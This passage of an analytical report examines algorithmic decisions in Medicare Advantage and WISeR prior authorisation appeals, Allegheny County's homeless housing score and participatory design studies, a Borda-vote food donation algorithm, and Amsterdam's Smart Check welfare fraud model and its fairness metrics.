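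The reversal rate among appealed denials does not show that four in five of all denials are mistakes, because few denials are appealed. The Lokken plaintiffs made a similar inference when they alleged that nH Predict had an error rate of 90 percent, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. But they also alleged that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. If both figures were right, 0.18 percent of denials were reversed, and we would not know how many of the 99.8 percent that were never appealed were mistakes.

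With KFF's figures, the gap is smaller but still enormous. Successful appeals account for 0.115 × 0.807, or about 9.3 percent of all denials. Nobody appealed another 88.5 percent. If *s* is the share of those that an appeal would have overturned, then the share of all denials that would not survive an appeal is

9.3 percent + 88.5 percent × *s*.

| Unappealed denials that an appeal would overturn | Share of all denials | Number in 2024 |
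|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 0.4 million |
| 10% | 18% | 0.7 million |
| 40% | 45% | 1.8 million |
| 81%, as among those appealed | 81% | 3.3 million |
| All | 98% | 4.0 million |

We would expect *s* to be lower than 81 percent, because doctors probably appeal when they are confident of winning and let a denial go when a cheaper treatment would do. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal, have nobody to help them or assume the insurer must be right. Trends in appeals also suggest that the unappealed cases aren't all weak. The share of denials appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, while the success rate stayed above 80 percent. If the additional appeals had been much weaker, the success rate should have fallen. This is only a hint, because the mix of patients and treatments also changed over those years.

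Even as a minimum for mistakes, the 9 percent may be too high. KFF points out that some original requests may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied, which would make the first denial reasonable given what the insurer had. The patient still waited, though, and a better form might have asked for the document. Failed appeals can also leave mistakes uncorrected, because the insurer reviews its own decision at this stage.

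Checking a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed them, is a direct way to estimate how many were wrong. The Inspector General of the US health department did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Reviewers examined 250 denials from one week in June 2019 and estimated that 13 percent of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. This estimate falls between the first two rows of the table. If the rate were the same in 2024, about 530,000 denials would have been wrong, more than the number overturned but far fewer than the 3.3 million suggested by the appeal success rate.

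In June 2024, 19 insurers with 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members denied 12 percent of requests for admission to nursing facilities, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). People appealed 18 percent of these denials and won 95 percent of the time, so at least 17 percent of all the denials were overturned. ASHE, an association of hospital engineers, reports from the same investigation that 97 percent of appeals against naviHealth's denials succeeded.

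Individual insurers denied from 0.4 to 23 percent of these requests. They all have to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, so a difference that large is hard to explain by their patients' health alone. But comparing insurers by denial rate can also mislead. KFF found that UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of all prior authorisation requests and Elevance 4.2 percent. Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth received one, so both issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

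A low success rate on appeal isn't necessarily reassuring either. The American Hospital Association reports that insurers overturned only 43 percent of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation. But they had denied 54 percent of those requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* (2026), so these patients faced a much higher chance of refusal and a lower chance of reversing it.

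None of these figures measure how often insurers end coverage of a stay early, the decision most closely tied to nH Predict. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked the three largest insurers for those numbers in July 2026. They also asked how many patients had won an appeal to keep their coverage and then received another termination notice, and how soon that notice came.

### Paying companies when Medicare doesn't pay

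In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, doctors have rarely needed approval in advance. That changed in six states on January 1, 2026, with a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) hired six technology companies to review requests for treatments it considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. CMS invited the companies to use AI, but a human clinician must review every denial.

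The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) quotes the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that the calculation uses "requests that did not result in a paid claim". According to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, CMS believes the companies have no reason to deny care wrongly, because it monitors denials and can cut their pay, and because they earn nothing from a denial that is overturned when a patient appeals.

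That last safeguard depends on successful appeals. Suppose a company denies 100 requests and nobody resubmits them. If patients appealed and won as often as they do in Medicare Advantage, the company would lose its payment for about nine. Under traditional Medicare's existing prior authorisation rules, people appealed 6.4 percent of denials in 2022 and won 28.7 percent of those appeals. At those rates, the company would lose its payment for about two. Low quality scores reduce a company's pay by only 5 to 10 percent, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS.

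The same records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, denied more than it approved. CMS told Virtix that providers had complained of blank or incomplete decision letters, and told another company, Zyter, that it had sent no decision letters at all. Decisions are hard for patients to appeal if they haven't received them. The companies are supposed to answer within three days, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. Zyter and a third company, Genzeon, blamed technical problems and a rushed start, and said they had since fixed most of the problems.

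WISeR may also affect patients whose doctors never make a request. Researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota compared the six states with the rest of the country over the first half of 2026. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in those states received 15 percent fewer steroid injections than expected, and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other targeted treatments. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. If doctors stopped making requests because the paperwork wasn't worth it, some patients who went without treatment have no denial to appeal and do not appear in any count of errors.

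### Feeling fairly treated

HCI researchers have mostly studied appeals by asking people how they feel about them. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment about social media moderation. Participants considered an unfavourable decision about content, with one of several forms of appeal or with none. The researchers expected an appeal to make the decision seem fairer, more accountable and more trustworthy, and to make people feel more in control. None of the designs did better than having no appeal.

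The appeals that participants wrote may help explain this. People objected to the decision itself, but also to moderation in general, the use of automation and the platform's inconsistency. Someone reviewing a single post can't do much about the last three.

A study of loan decisions was more encouraging. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws, Balayn and colleagues (2023) showed 267 participants algorithmic loan decisions and varied whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Both perceptions contributed to how fair the process seemed overall. They found no evidence that human oversight helped.

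This last result is surprising because job seekers in the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues valued having a person decide more than any other safeguard. But the job seekers had a different task. They chose between two systems side by side, which makes a missing human easy to notice. Loan applicants in the other study also worried that involving people would slow the decision, and that allowing for personal circumstances would make decisions less consistent.

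Neither study can show whether an appeal corrects mistakes, because the participants were not facing real decisions that might be wrong. An appeal process can leave people feeling well treated and still correct few mistakes. For example, two insurers might each wrongly deny 200 patients. The first has a friendly website and a patient telephone line, and four in five of the people who appeal say they were treated well, but only 20 patients get their care. The second sends curt letters that annoy nearly everyone, but an independent doctor rechecks every denial and 150 patients get their care. A satisfaction survey would favour the first insurer even though the second corrected far more of its mistakes.

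An evaluation of the appeals process should ask people how it treated them, including those who gave up. Patients who find an appeal humiliating may not file the next one, and their doctors may stop sending requests. A patient whose denial was correct also deserves to know that somebody considered her case. Separately, doctors who don't work for the insurer should check how many wrong denials the process caught and how long that took.

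### Appeals for people who are ill

Two papers address how to make algorithmic decisions contestable. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyses what people and organisations told the Australian government about its draft AI ethics principles. Respondents disagreed about what contestability meant, but they generally saw it as protection for individuals and described something much like appealing a decision made by a person. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) draws on earlier research to propose features and practices for making a system open to human intervention from its first design onwards. They include a way to request human review, tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system, and monitoring after launch. The framework is a synthesis, so it can't show which features would get more patients their care.

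A rough calculation suggests that getting more Medicare Advantage denials reviewed would achieve much more than improving the quality of reviews. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 people a place in a nursing facility. If they appeal and win at the rates the Inspector General found, 18 will appeal and about 17 will get in. Perfect reviewers would help one more person. If 50 people appealed instead and won at the same rate, about 47 would get in.

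The most effective change would probably be to review denials without waiting for patients to appeal. Insurers could automatically send every denial to an independent doctor. At half an hour each, reviewing all 4.1 million denials would take roughly 1,200 doctors working full time, for a programme with 33 million members. That is expensive, but Medicare could begin with nursing facility admissions, where insurers overturn nearly all the denials that people appeal. A cheaper option would be to attach the detailed explanation to the original notice, so that a patient in step 5 could see whether she has grounds to appeal before filing one.

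Deadlines usually bind both sides, but a patient who is late can lose her right to appeal, whereas when a WISeR company was late, the patient waited longer. Medicare could instead treat a reviewer's missed deadline as approval. A company that is often late would then cost Medicare money, and the government could recover some of it from the company. Automatic approval is technically easy. Shortly before the launch, one of the WISeR companies, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was.

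Who pays during the review also matters. Suppose a nursing facility charges 400 dollars a day and an appeal takes ten days. If coverage stops at once, a patient who stays will owe 4,000 dollars if she loses. A patient without savings has to go home, and a reversal ten days later can't give her back the therapy she missed. Continuing coverage until the decision would protect both patients, but it would also give everyone a reason to appeal, including people ready to leave. The insurer could limit the added expense by deciding within two days.

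Many of these patients will need someone to appeal for them. In later interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, Yurrita and colleagues found that people wanted help understanding and contesting a decision, and wanted to know who was responsible for it. Someone recovering from a stroke is likely to need all of this more. The nursing facility's staff are well placed to help because they already have the patient's records and know how far she can walk, but the facility earns money from every extra day she stays. An independent advocate would have no such interest, and could act on the day of the notice if the insurer sent it to both the patient and the advocate.

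Finally, a successful appeal should help other patients with the same problem. The department that ran Robodebt corrected the debts of people who won at the tribunal but kept averaging everyone else's income. If an appeal shows that a medical director applied a stricter test than Medicare's, the insurer could search for other denials with the same stated reason and reopen them.

Insurers have little incentive to do this on their own. Some members of Congress want to penalise insurers whose denials are overturned too often, but an insurer that decides its own appeals could avoid the penalty by rejecting more appeals. A regulator could avoid this problem by drawing its own sample of denials that nobody appealed. With 500 cases a year from a large insurer, it could estimate the share of wrong denials to within about four or five percentage points, and some of the patients might still be able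 to use the care they were denied.

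## Ranking people for housing: asking those who are ranked

When a county has too few homes, moving one homeless person up the waiting list moves someone else down. Medicare appeals are different, because no patient loses care when another wins an appeal against an insurer. A housing appeal can correct a mistake in a person's records, but it can't settle who should come first. Someone has to choose a rule for that, and the people it ranks could help choose it.

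Allegheny County, which scores families for child welfare investigations, also scores homeless people for housing. It assessed more than 2,000 eligible households in 2019, when only about 800 places became available, according to its Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026).

### How the county ranks people

Federal funding rules require local homeless services to use an assessment tool that puts the most vulnerable people first. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common one, an interview called the VI-SPDAT. In Allegheny County it took about 45 minutes and included questions about drug use, risky behaviour and mental illness. On a scale from 1 to 16, single white adults scored 8.4 on average and single Black adults 7.5, although county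 records suggested that the two groups faced similar risks.

In August 2020, the county replaced the interview with the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), which relies on government records:

1. A homeless person contacts a county office or meets an outreach worker, who checks whether they qualify for an assessment.
2. Software looks up their records in the Data Warehouse, which also supplies the child welfare score. The records include criminal charges, jail stays, medical claims and time in shelters.
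3. Four models predict what will happen over the next 12 months if the person stays unhoused. They cover a mental health hospital stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, and any use of a shelter or contact with a street outreach team.
4. The software converts each prediction into points, adds them up and turns the total into a score from 1 to 10.
5. If the county has less than 90 days of records, or the worker has another reason to doubt the score, the worker can use a short questionnaire instead. This gives a second score, and the higher of the two counts.
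6. When a place comes free, a county coordinator refers someone from the top of the list. If the county can't reach a person for 45 days, it takes them off the list unless they are in a shelter or an outreach programme.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) lists up to 5 points each for the hospital, jail and emergency room predictions and up to 15 for the homelessness prediction, which makes up half of the maximum score. Before an update in 2025, the homelessness prediction did not count toward the score, so someone who was almost certain to return to a shelter but rarely saw a doctor or a police officer could score close to the bottom.

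People can't opt out of being scored if the county has enough data on them. County staff and housing providers see the score. In early 2020, shelter residents told the county that they wanted to understand their position on the waiting list. In January 2026, the county was still considering how to tell them.

### How often the score is wrong

The county tested the updated tool on people who had not received housing.

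| Event within 12 months | Everyone assessed | People scoring 10 | Share of all cases found among people scoring 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health hospital stay | 12% | 29% | 26% |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 24% | 46% | 21% |
| Jail booking | 16% | 39% | 22% |
| Shelter or street outreach | 32% | 58% | 16% |

A score of 10 is therefore a real warning, but 42 percent of the people who get one do not reappear in a shelter or meet an outreach team. Of everyone who does reappear, 84 percent scored below 10. This outcome is also only a proxy for homelessness, because someone sleeping in a tent that no outreach worker visits is recorded as not homeless.

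The older version was much worse at predicting who would use a shelter or meet an outreach team in the following year. When one person who would and one who would not were picked at random, it gave the first the higher score about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The update raised this to 68 percent. By then the county had been ranking people with the tool for five years, and it acknowledges that the tool had not effectively prioritised those at highest risk of homelessness.

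Replacing the interview also did not clearly narrow the racial gap in who got help. Cheng and colleagues, one of whom led the AHA's development, studied 6,542 assessments of single adults. Before the change, 14.5 percent of assessments of Black adults led to a place in a housing programme, compared with 17.6 percent for white adults. Afterwards, the figures were 19.5 and 23.3 percent.

The two groups did about equally well when the records-based score decided their rank. Most of the gap between them came from the questionnaire, which could raise a person's rank but never lower it, because only the higher score counts. White people were twice as likely to get the questionnaire, largely because the county had fewer records on them, and people with long county files seldom got it. The numbers are small (399 questionnaires), and differences in eligibility, such as how long people had been homeless,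 explain part of the gap.

The county's documents don't make clear whether the model uses race. The FAQ says it does not. But the methodology report, published the same month, lists race among the possible inputs, and the homelessness model uses 29 of the 30 possible demographic inputs.

### Drawing the system as a comic

If a researcher asks people in a shelter what they think of AI in homeless services, some may answer that a computer can't understand their lives. That answer is worth hearing, but it won't help a developer decide whether a model should count emergency room visits. People can object to counting those visits only if they know the model does it. A survey about which group should be housed first has the opposite problem, because it gets precise answers but doesn't let respondents question whether people should be ranked at all.

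Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, tried to avoid both problems with "comicboarding", a method that earlier researchers had used with children. They give the system a pseudonym, but the county reports they cite are Allegheny's. They turned those reports into eight short comic strips, one for each stage of building and running the system:

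- what problem it should solve
- what task it should perform
- what data it uses
- what it predicts
- how developers train it
- how they test it
- how staff use it
- how the county collects feedback

Each strip began with a few panels that explained a choice the developers had faced, such as what to predict to find the people in most danger. The next panel was blank, and the participant suggested what should go in it. The researcher then shared anonymous answers from earlier participants. After discussing those, the participant saw the last panel, which showed what the county had chosen, and compared it with their own idea. The strip about the overall problem came at the end, when people knew enough about the system to question its purpose. The last panel of that strip stayed open.

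The method also dealt with some practical obstacles. Pictures helped people who read poorly. The main character was a fictional person of no stated gender, so participants could talk about "them" when a subject was too painful or embarrassing to discuss as their own. Each session was one-to-one, so unhoused people could answer county workers' arguments without having to face the workers themselves.

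Twelve of the 21 participants were or had been homeless. The others were four county outreach workers and five staff of non-profit organisations. Sessions lasted 108 minutes on average, and participants received 60 dollars.

### What the participants criticised

Some participants rejected ranking altogether. They wanted the county to build more housing or prevent homelessness, much as parents in the child welfare discussion groups had wanted money to go to families instead of predictive tools. Others accepted that the county had to rank people but distrusted its reasons for choosing these predictions. Hospital stays and jail bookings are expensive, and one non-profit worker thought the model measured costs to powerful institutions more than harm to people.

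The county has some evidence against this last criticism. In a separate check, people in the top tenth for predicted risk were about twice as likely as the rest to die within a year, so the predictions track danger as well as expense. But even if the predictions hold on average, some groups can be in more danger than their records suggest, and the participants described several.

County workers said that some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. One worker also said that "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need". A man might go to the emergency room every week for two years, then move into a tent and stop going, and his predicted risk could fall just as his health got worse. One formerly homeless man had gone to hospital in severe pain and left after staff searched him a third time, apparently because his records suggested he would have drugs. People who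 avoid hospitals after such experiences have few records in the data, and free clinics may keep none that the county can use.

Records also go out of date. A woman who had been homeless after leaving foster care was at risk of it again because she was too ill to work. She had called the county to update her information but couldn't reach anyone.

Frontline workers had learned little about how the score worked. One described a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored 3. The county says staff can always raise such cases for discussion, but this worker said they were "really not supposed to" use the questionnaire just because they disagreed with a score. The worker spent a great deal of their own time getting the man help another way.

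The participants disagreed about whether the model should consider race. A non-profit worker asked how the county could call a model fair if it ignored race, given the discrimination that Black people face. An African American participant who was homeless thought race should make no difference because anyone can end up on the street.

The study had 21 participants, many recruited through outreach workers they already trusted, so it can't show how common any of these views is. Kuo and colleagues also didn't compare the comics with ordinary interviews. The sample matters less for finding faults, though. If one person explains that she goes to the emergency room to keep warm, the developers learn something about their data, even if none of the other 20 do.

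### What became of the findings

Some non-profit workers contacted the county afterwards about the problems they found. The woman with the outdated records planned to send in new medical documents, since she now knew they could affect her score. One county worker decided to be more open with people about what their scores meant.

The study's effect on the model is harder to find. Participants had complained that the data were out of date, and the 2025 update used newer data. The update also added homelessness as an outcome, which made the score less dependent on hospitals and jails. However, the county says it added this outcome because of evidence that its housing programmes prevent future homelessness, so the study may not have influenced that change. The predictions that participants criticised still make up half of the points.

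The update may have worsened one of the problems they raised. A non-profit worker had argued that a 25-year-old woman newly alone on the street could be in more danger than someone with years of experience there, yet would score close to zero. Men are more likely than women to return to shelters or meet outreach teams, so adding that outcome moved men up the list. In the county's comparison, women's share of single people scoring 10 fell from 30 to 23 percent. The county concluded that the update did not substantially change who gets housing. A woman waiting for housing might have disagreed, but the FAQ lists no meetings with affected groups after May 2020.

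### Giving each participant a vote

Participants in a Pittsburgh project had much more control over a narrower question. 412 Food Rescue is a charity that collects surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, and 20 percent of the organisations were getting 70 percent of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, had donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff design an algorithm to recommend recipients:

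1. From earlier interviews, the researchers chose eight factors, such as travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the number of weeks since the last donation.
2. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose one from each pair. Software estimated how much weight the participant gave each factor. If a volunteer kept choosing poorer areas over nearer ones, for instance, her model would give poverty more weight.
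3. Fifteen participants also wrote their own rule by assigning points to the factors. They then saw where the two models disagreed and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five their own rule.
4. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings.
5. A dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations, with an explanation of how each group ranked them, and makes the decision.

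Under the Borda rule, an organisation in position *k* on a list of *m* gets *m* − *k* points. With three organisations, first place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. The participants also discussed how much each group's vote should count. On average they gave 46 percent of the voting weight to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors.

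Suppose a bakery has spare bread that could go to a church one mile away, a school four miles away or a food pantry in a poor area nine miles away. For simplicity, everyone within a group votes the same way.

| Group (votes) | Ranking | Church | School | Pantry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (46) | church, school, pantry | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations (24) | pantry, school, church | 0 | 24 | 48 |
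| Volunteers (19) | pantry, church, school | 19 | 0 | 38 |
| Donors (11) | pantry, school, church | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | | 111 | 81 | 108 |

The church wins, although three of the four groups, with 54 percent of the votes, put the pantry first. If each group had 25 votes, the pantry would win by 150 points to 75. So the choice of voters and weights can matter as much as the voters' preferences.

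The real vote left out the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients knew little about how the deliveries worked, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations represented them instead, though one of the people whose models voted worked at an animal shelter. In the example, the bread would go to the pantry if a single vote moved from the staff to clients who agreed with the recipient organisations.

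*WeBuildAI* reports a test of the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. With the algorithm, the half of organisations receiving the least would have got about 20 percent of the donations instead of 5 percent. Inequality would have fallen from 68 to 42 on a scale where 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets them all. More food would have gone to poorer areas, and the median trip would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

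These are good results, but they come from a simulation in which the charity always followed the algorithm. A busy dispatcher choosing from twelve recommendations might keep picking the familiar names. The test also can't show that the voting caused the improvement. Choosing recipients at random spread the donations even more evenly (32 on the same scale), so part of the gain probably came from no longer relying on dispatchers' memories. Nobody tested a formula written by one sensible employee, which might have done just as well.

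The charity's staff had assumed volunteers would care most about short drives, but the process showed that several gave as much weight to need. It also showed that people's stated values depend on how the question is asked. One staff member focused on travel time when comparing pairs, because the pairs reminded her of daily problems, but favoured poorer areas when she wrote her own rule. She chose the model that put travel time first.

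### The case against participation

Critics of participation in AI design think most of it changes very little. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado and colleagues surveyed more than 80 papers and found that most projects consulted people without letting them decide anything important. They also criticised the field for having no shared principles. In *Participatory AI* (2025), Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues cite the same survey to show that most participation happens after developers have made the main technical choices. They also summarise a warning by Sloane and colleagues that "participation washing" often exploits the people who take part.

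Allegheny County's consultation fits much of this description. The county began work on a housing model in 2017 and presented early results to service providers in December 2018. It first asked homeless people for their views in January 2020, seven months before the launch. The county's *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020) describes five groups with 29 shelter residents in total. The script instructed facilitators to tell residents that feedback from experts had been "very supportive so far".

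The complaint about unpaid labour is weaker in these cases because participants were paid. The county gave each person a 15-dollar gift card for an hour and a half. That is 10 dollars an hour, the same rate the food project paid. Kuo and colleagues paid about 33 dollars an hour. None of these rates is generous for helping to design a public system, but the bigger problem for participants may be spending time on advice that nobody uses.

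Unrepresentative participation is a more serious problem when a project is setting weights than when it is looking for faults. A missing group has no vote on the weights, whereas a search for faults might lose one insight without it. All but one of the participants in the food project were white, and the county spoke only to people already in shelters. People missing from the data because they avoid public services are also unlikely to attend a public agency's focus group. Birhane and colleagues' *Power to the People?* (2022) points out that abstaining can be a form of participation, but an attendance sheet does not record why somebody stayed away.

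The county more subtly uses clients' approval to shield its ranking from criticism. It reports that clients preferred the new process, and they probably did, since the alternative was a long interview about their worst experiences. But they could prefer a shorter interview without agreeing that a jail booking should move someone up the housing list.

### Why objections disappear

Part of the explanation is commercial. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents from 29 public and non-profit organisations, then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. The documents recommend participation for reasons such as sharing power and anticipating harm, but the study found that companies involved people mainly to please customers and comply with rules. Most survey respondents came from a paid research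 platform, so they may not represent the industry. Still, the result is plausible, because the usual software development methods involve customers and users, and the people a product ranks may be neither.

That can't explain why a county, which has no customers, would ignore advice. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, blame the way public bodies keep records. An agency can easily document how many people attended and which themes they raised. A demand not to build the system doesn't fit in a list of suggested improvements, so it gets left out. They call this the "legibility trap" and argue that even well-meaning officials fall into it. Their evidence is 22 public documents about the Allegheny child welfare tool, police surveillance in Detroit, and Oakland's law on community control of surveillance.

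In 2020, during the county's housing consultation, which Kuo and colleagues did not study, a shelter resident pointed out that people go to hospital for different reasons, including shelter. This challenged one of the model's predictions, and county workers made the same point to Kuo and colleagues after the launch. In its report, the county listed the comment under potential bias and replied that it had tested the model for bias by race, gender, disability, age and veteran status. Those tests can't detect whether someone went to hospital for shelter, but the county kept the prediction.

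Pandey and Saxena's theory is harder to test than this example suggests. If an agency ignores people, that supports the theory, but careful documentation of their views can support it too. Pandey and Saxena say that Oakland's partial success does not count against their argument, and it is unclear what would. Documents also can't reveal why officials made a decision. The county may have considered the hospital problem and decided that the prediction was useful anyway.

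### What influence would require

Kuo's participants could question any part of the system but could not make decisions about it. The food project's participants made many decisions, but the charity and the researchers had already chosen the question. To have real influence over a housing score, people would need some power over its objective, and they would need to see what each option would do.

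The Allegheny County Department of Human Services estimates in *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* that giving housing to the people likely to stay longest in shelters would prevent 120 percent more shelter days than following current federal criteria. But this rule would do nothing for a woman who sleeps in her car because she is afraid of shelters. Before picking a rule, the county could use its data to show a panel of people who have been homeless how many women, young people and rough sleepers each of several rules would house, and ask the panel to compare them.

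Homeless people would also need a way to stop the system. Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, with researchers and trade unions working together, and Pandey and Saxena argue that it worked because unions had power of their own. One project ended in a legal agreement that the union had the power to enforce. Homeless people have no comparable power, and an advisory body such as Amsterdam's client council can object to a system but cannot stop it.

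A veto has risks in housing, though. Stopping the AHA would not create homes, and federal rules would still require the county to rank people. In 2020, a veto might have kept the old interview, which predicted harm less well and gave Black people lower scores. Current shelter residents also have a personal interest in which rule is chosen. It would be safer to let a panel delay a launch until the county had publicly compared the tool with a named alternative and answered the panel's objections. An elected council could then make the final decision and defend it to everyone, including people who took no part in the discussions.

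Finally, participants would have to learn what happened next. A county outreach worker remembered homeless people coming in to discuss the AHA before its launch, and had heard nothing about it since. The county could invite them back every year to see who got housing and what became of those who scored 3. The county's data would show some of the deaths and hospital stays, but it would have to send someone to look for people who had dropped out of the records, starting with the man in the abandoned house.

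## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a welfare model tested and abandoned

Allegheny County kept its housing score after homeless people and outreach workers had pointed out its faults. Amsterdam also went ahead with its model despite opposition from representatives of the people it would assess, but the city then tested it on real welfare applications and dropped it after seeing the results. Amsterdam had taken nearly every precaution that specialists in responsible AI recommend, so the case helps to show how much careful development can achieve.

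Amsterdam had reasons to be careful. In the national childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, after using an algorithm to draw up risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), produced with MIT Technology Review. Rotterdam had its own model for welfare fraud, which used 315 variables. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reports that journalists tested the model and found that a non-Dutch mother struggling for money was among the profiles with the highest risk. Rotterdam has since dropped it. Amsterdam had also once used the Fraud Scorecard, a crude program that more than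 a hundred Dutch municipalities ran over two decades, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*.

### What Smart Check did

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. It wanted to replace the first screening, in which a caseworker reads each welfare application and decides whether to send it to investigators. The government's public register of algorithms, in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, sets out the new process:

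1. Someone applies for welfare to cover living costs. Every such application goes through the model.
2. The model uses 15 data points from the application and the population register, such as the person's assets, income, earlier benefits and number of addresses.
3. It calculates a risk score. If the score is above 0.56, the application gets the label "investigation-worthy".
4. An employee of the enforcement department checks whether the label is justified.
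5. If it is, a second employee investigates and gives an opinion.
6. A third employee, in the income department, decides whether to pay the benefit.

Staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged. An investigator could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the home unannounced, and the applicant might wait longer for money. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told the reporters that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, and that in those cases the city had "wrongly harassed people".

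The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, which learns how much each data point should raise or lower the score and adds up the results. Staff could therefore see, for example, that an applicant's four addresses had raised her score and her low savings had reduced it. This would explain the score, but not whether moving house often was related to a mistake on her form.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. It hoped to carry out fewer investigations and find something in a larger share of them. One internal document predicted that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save 2.4 million euros.

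### Reviews and the first bias test

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights, and wrote instructions to discourage staff from trusting the model too much.

Sennay Ghebreab, who leads a university AI laboratory that the city consulted, pointed out that a model trained on past investigations can pick up the caseworkers' biases, much as Allegheny's child welfare tool can from past removals. The city also admitted that deciding which old cases had been worth investigating was partly subjective.

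The city tested the first model for bias by running it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

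The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which agencies seldom do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's bias.

Outsiders can check much of this because the city gave Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the reporters instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. This method requires trusting the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, though the reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

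### Four ways to count wrongly flagged people

A model can treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. The table uses the percentages that Lighthouse Reports published for the first model, and the numbers of people are calculated from them.

| Per 1,000 people in each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| People with nothing to investigate | 530 | 403 |
| People flagged | 346 | 530 |
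| People wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

*Statistical parity* requires the model to flag the same share of each group, which it clearly did not do. The last three rows give the *false positive share*, the *false positive rate* and the *false discovery rate*. The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first two measures, but worse for Dutch applicants on the third, because a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake.

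Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city needs to know only how many people it flagged and then cleared. To calculate the false positive rate, it would also need to know how many of the people it never investigated would have been cleared.

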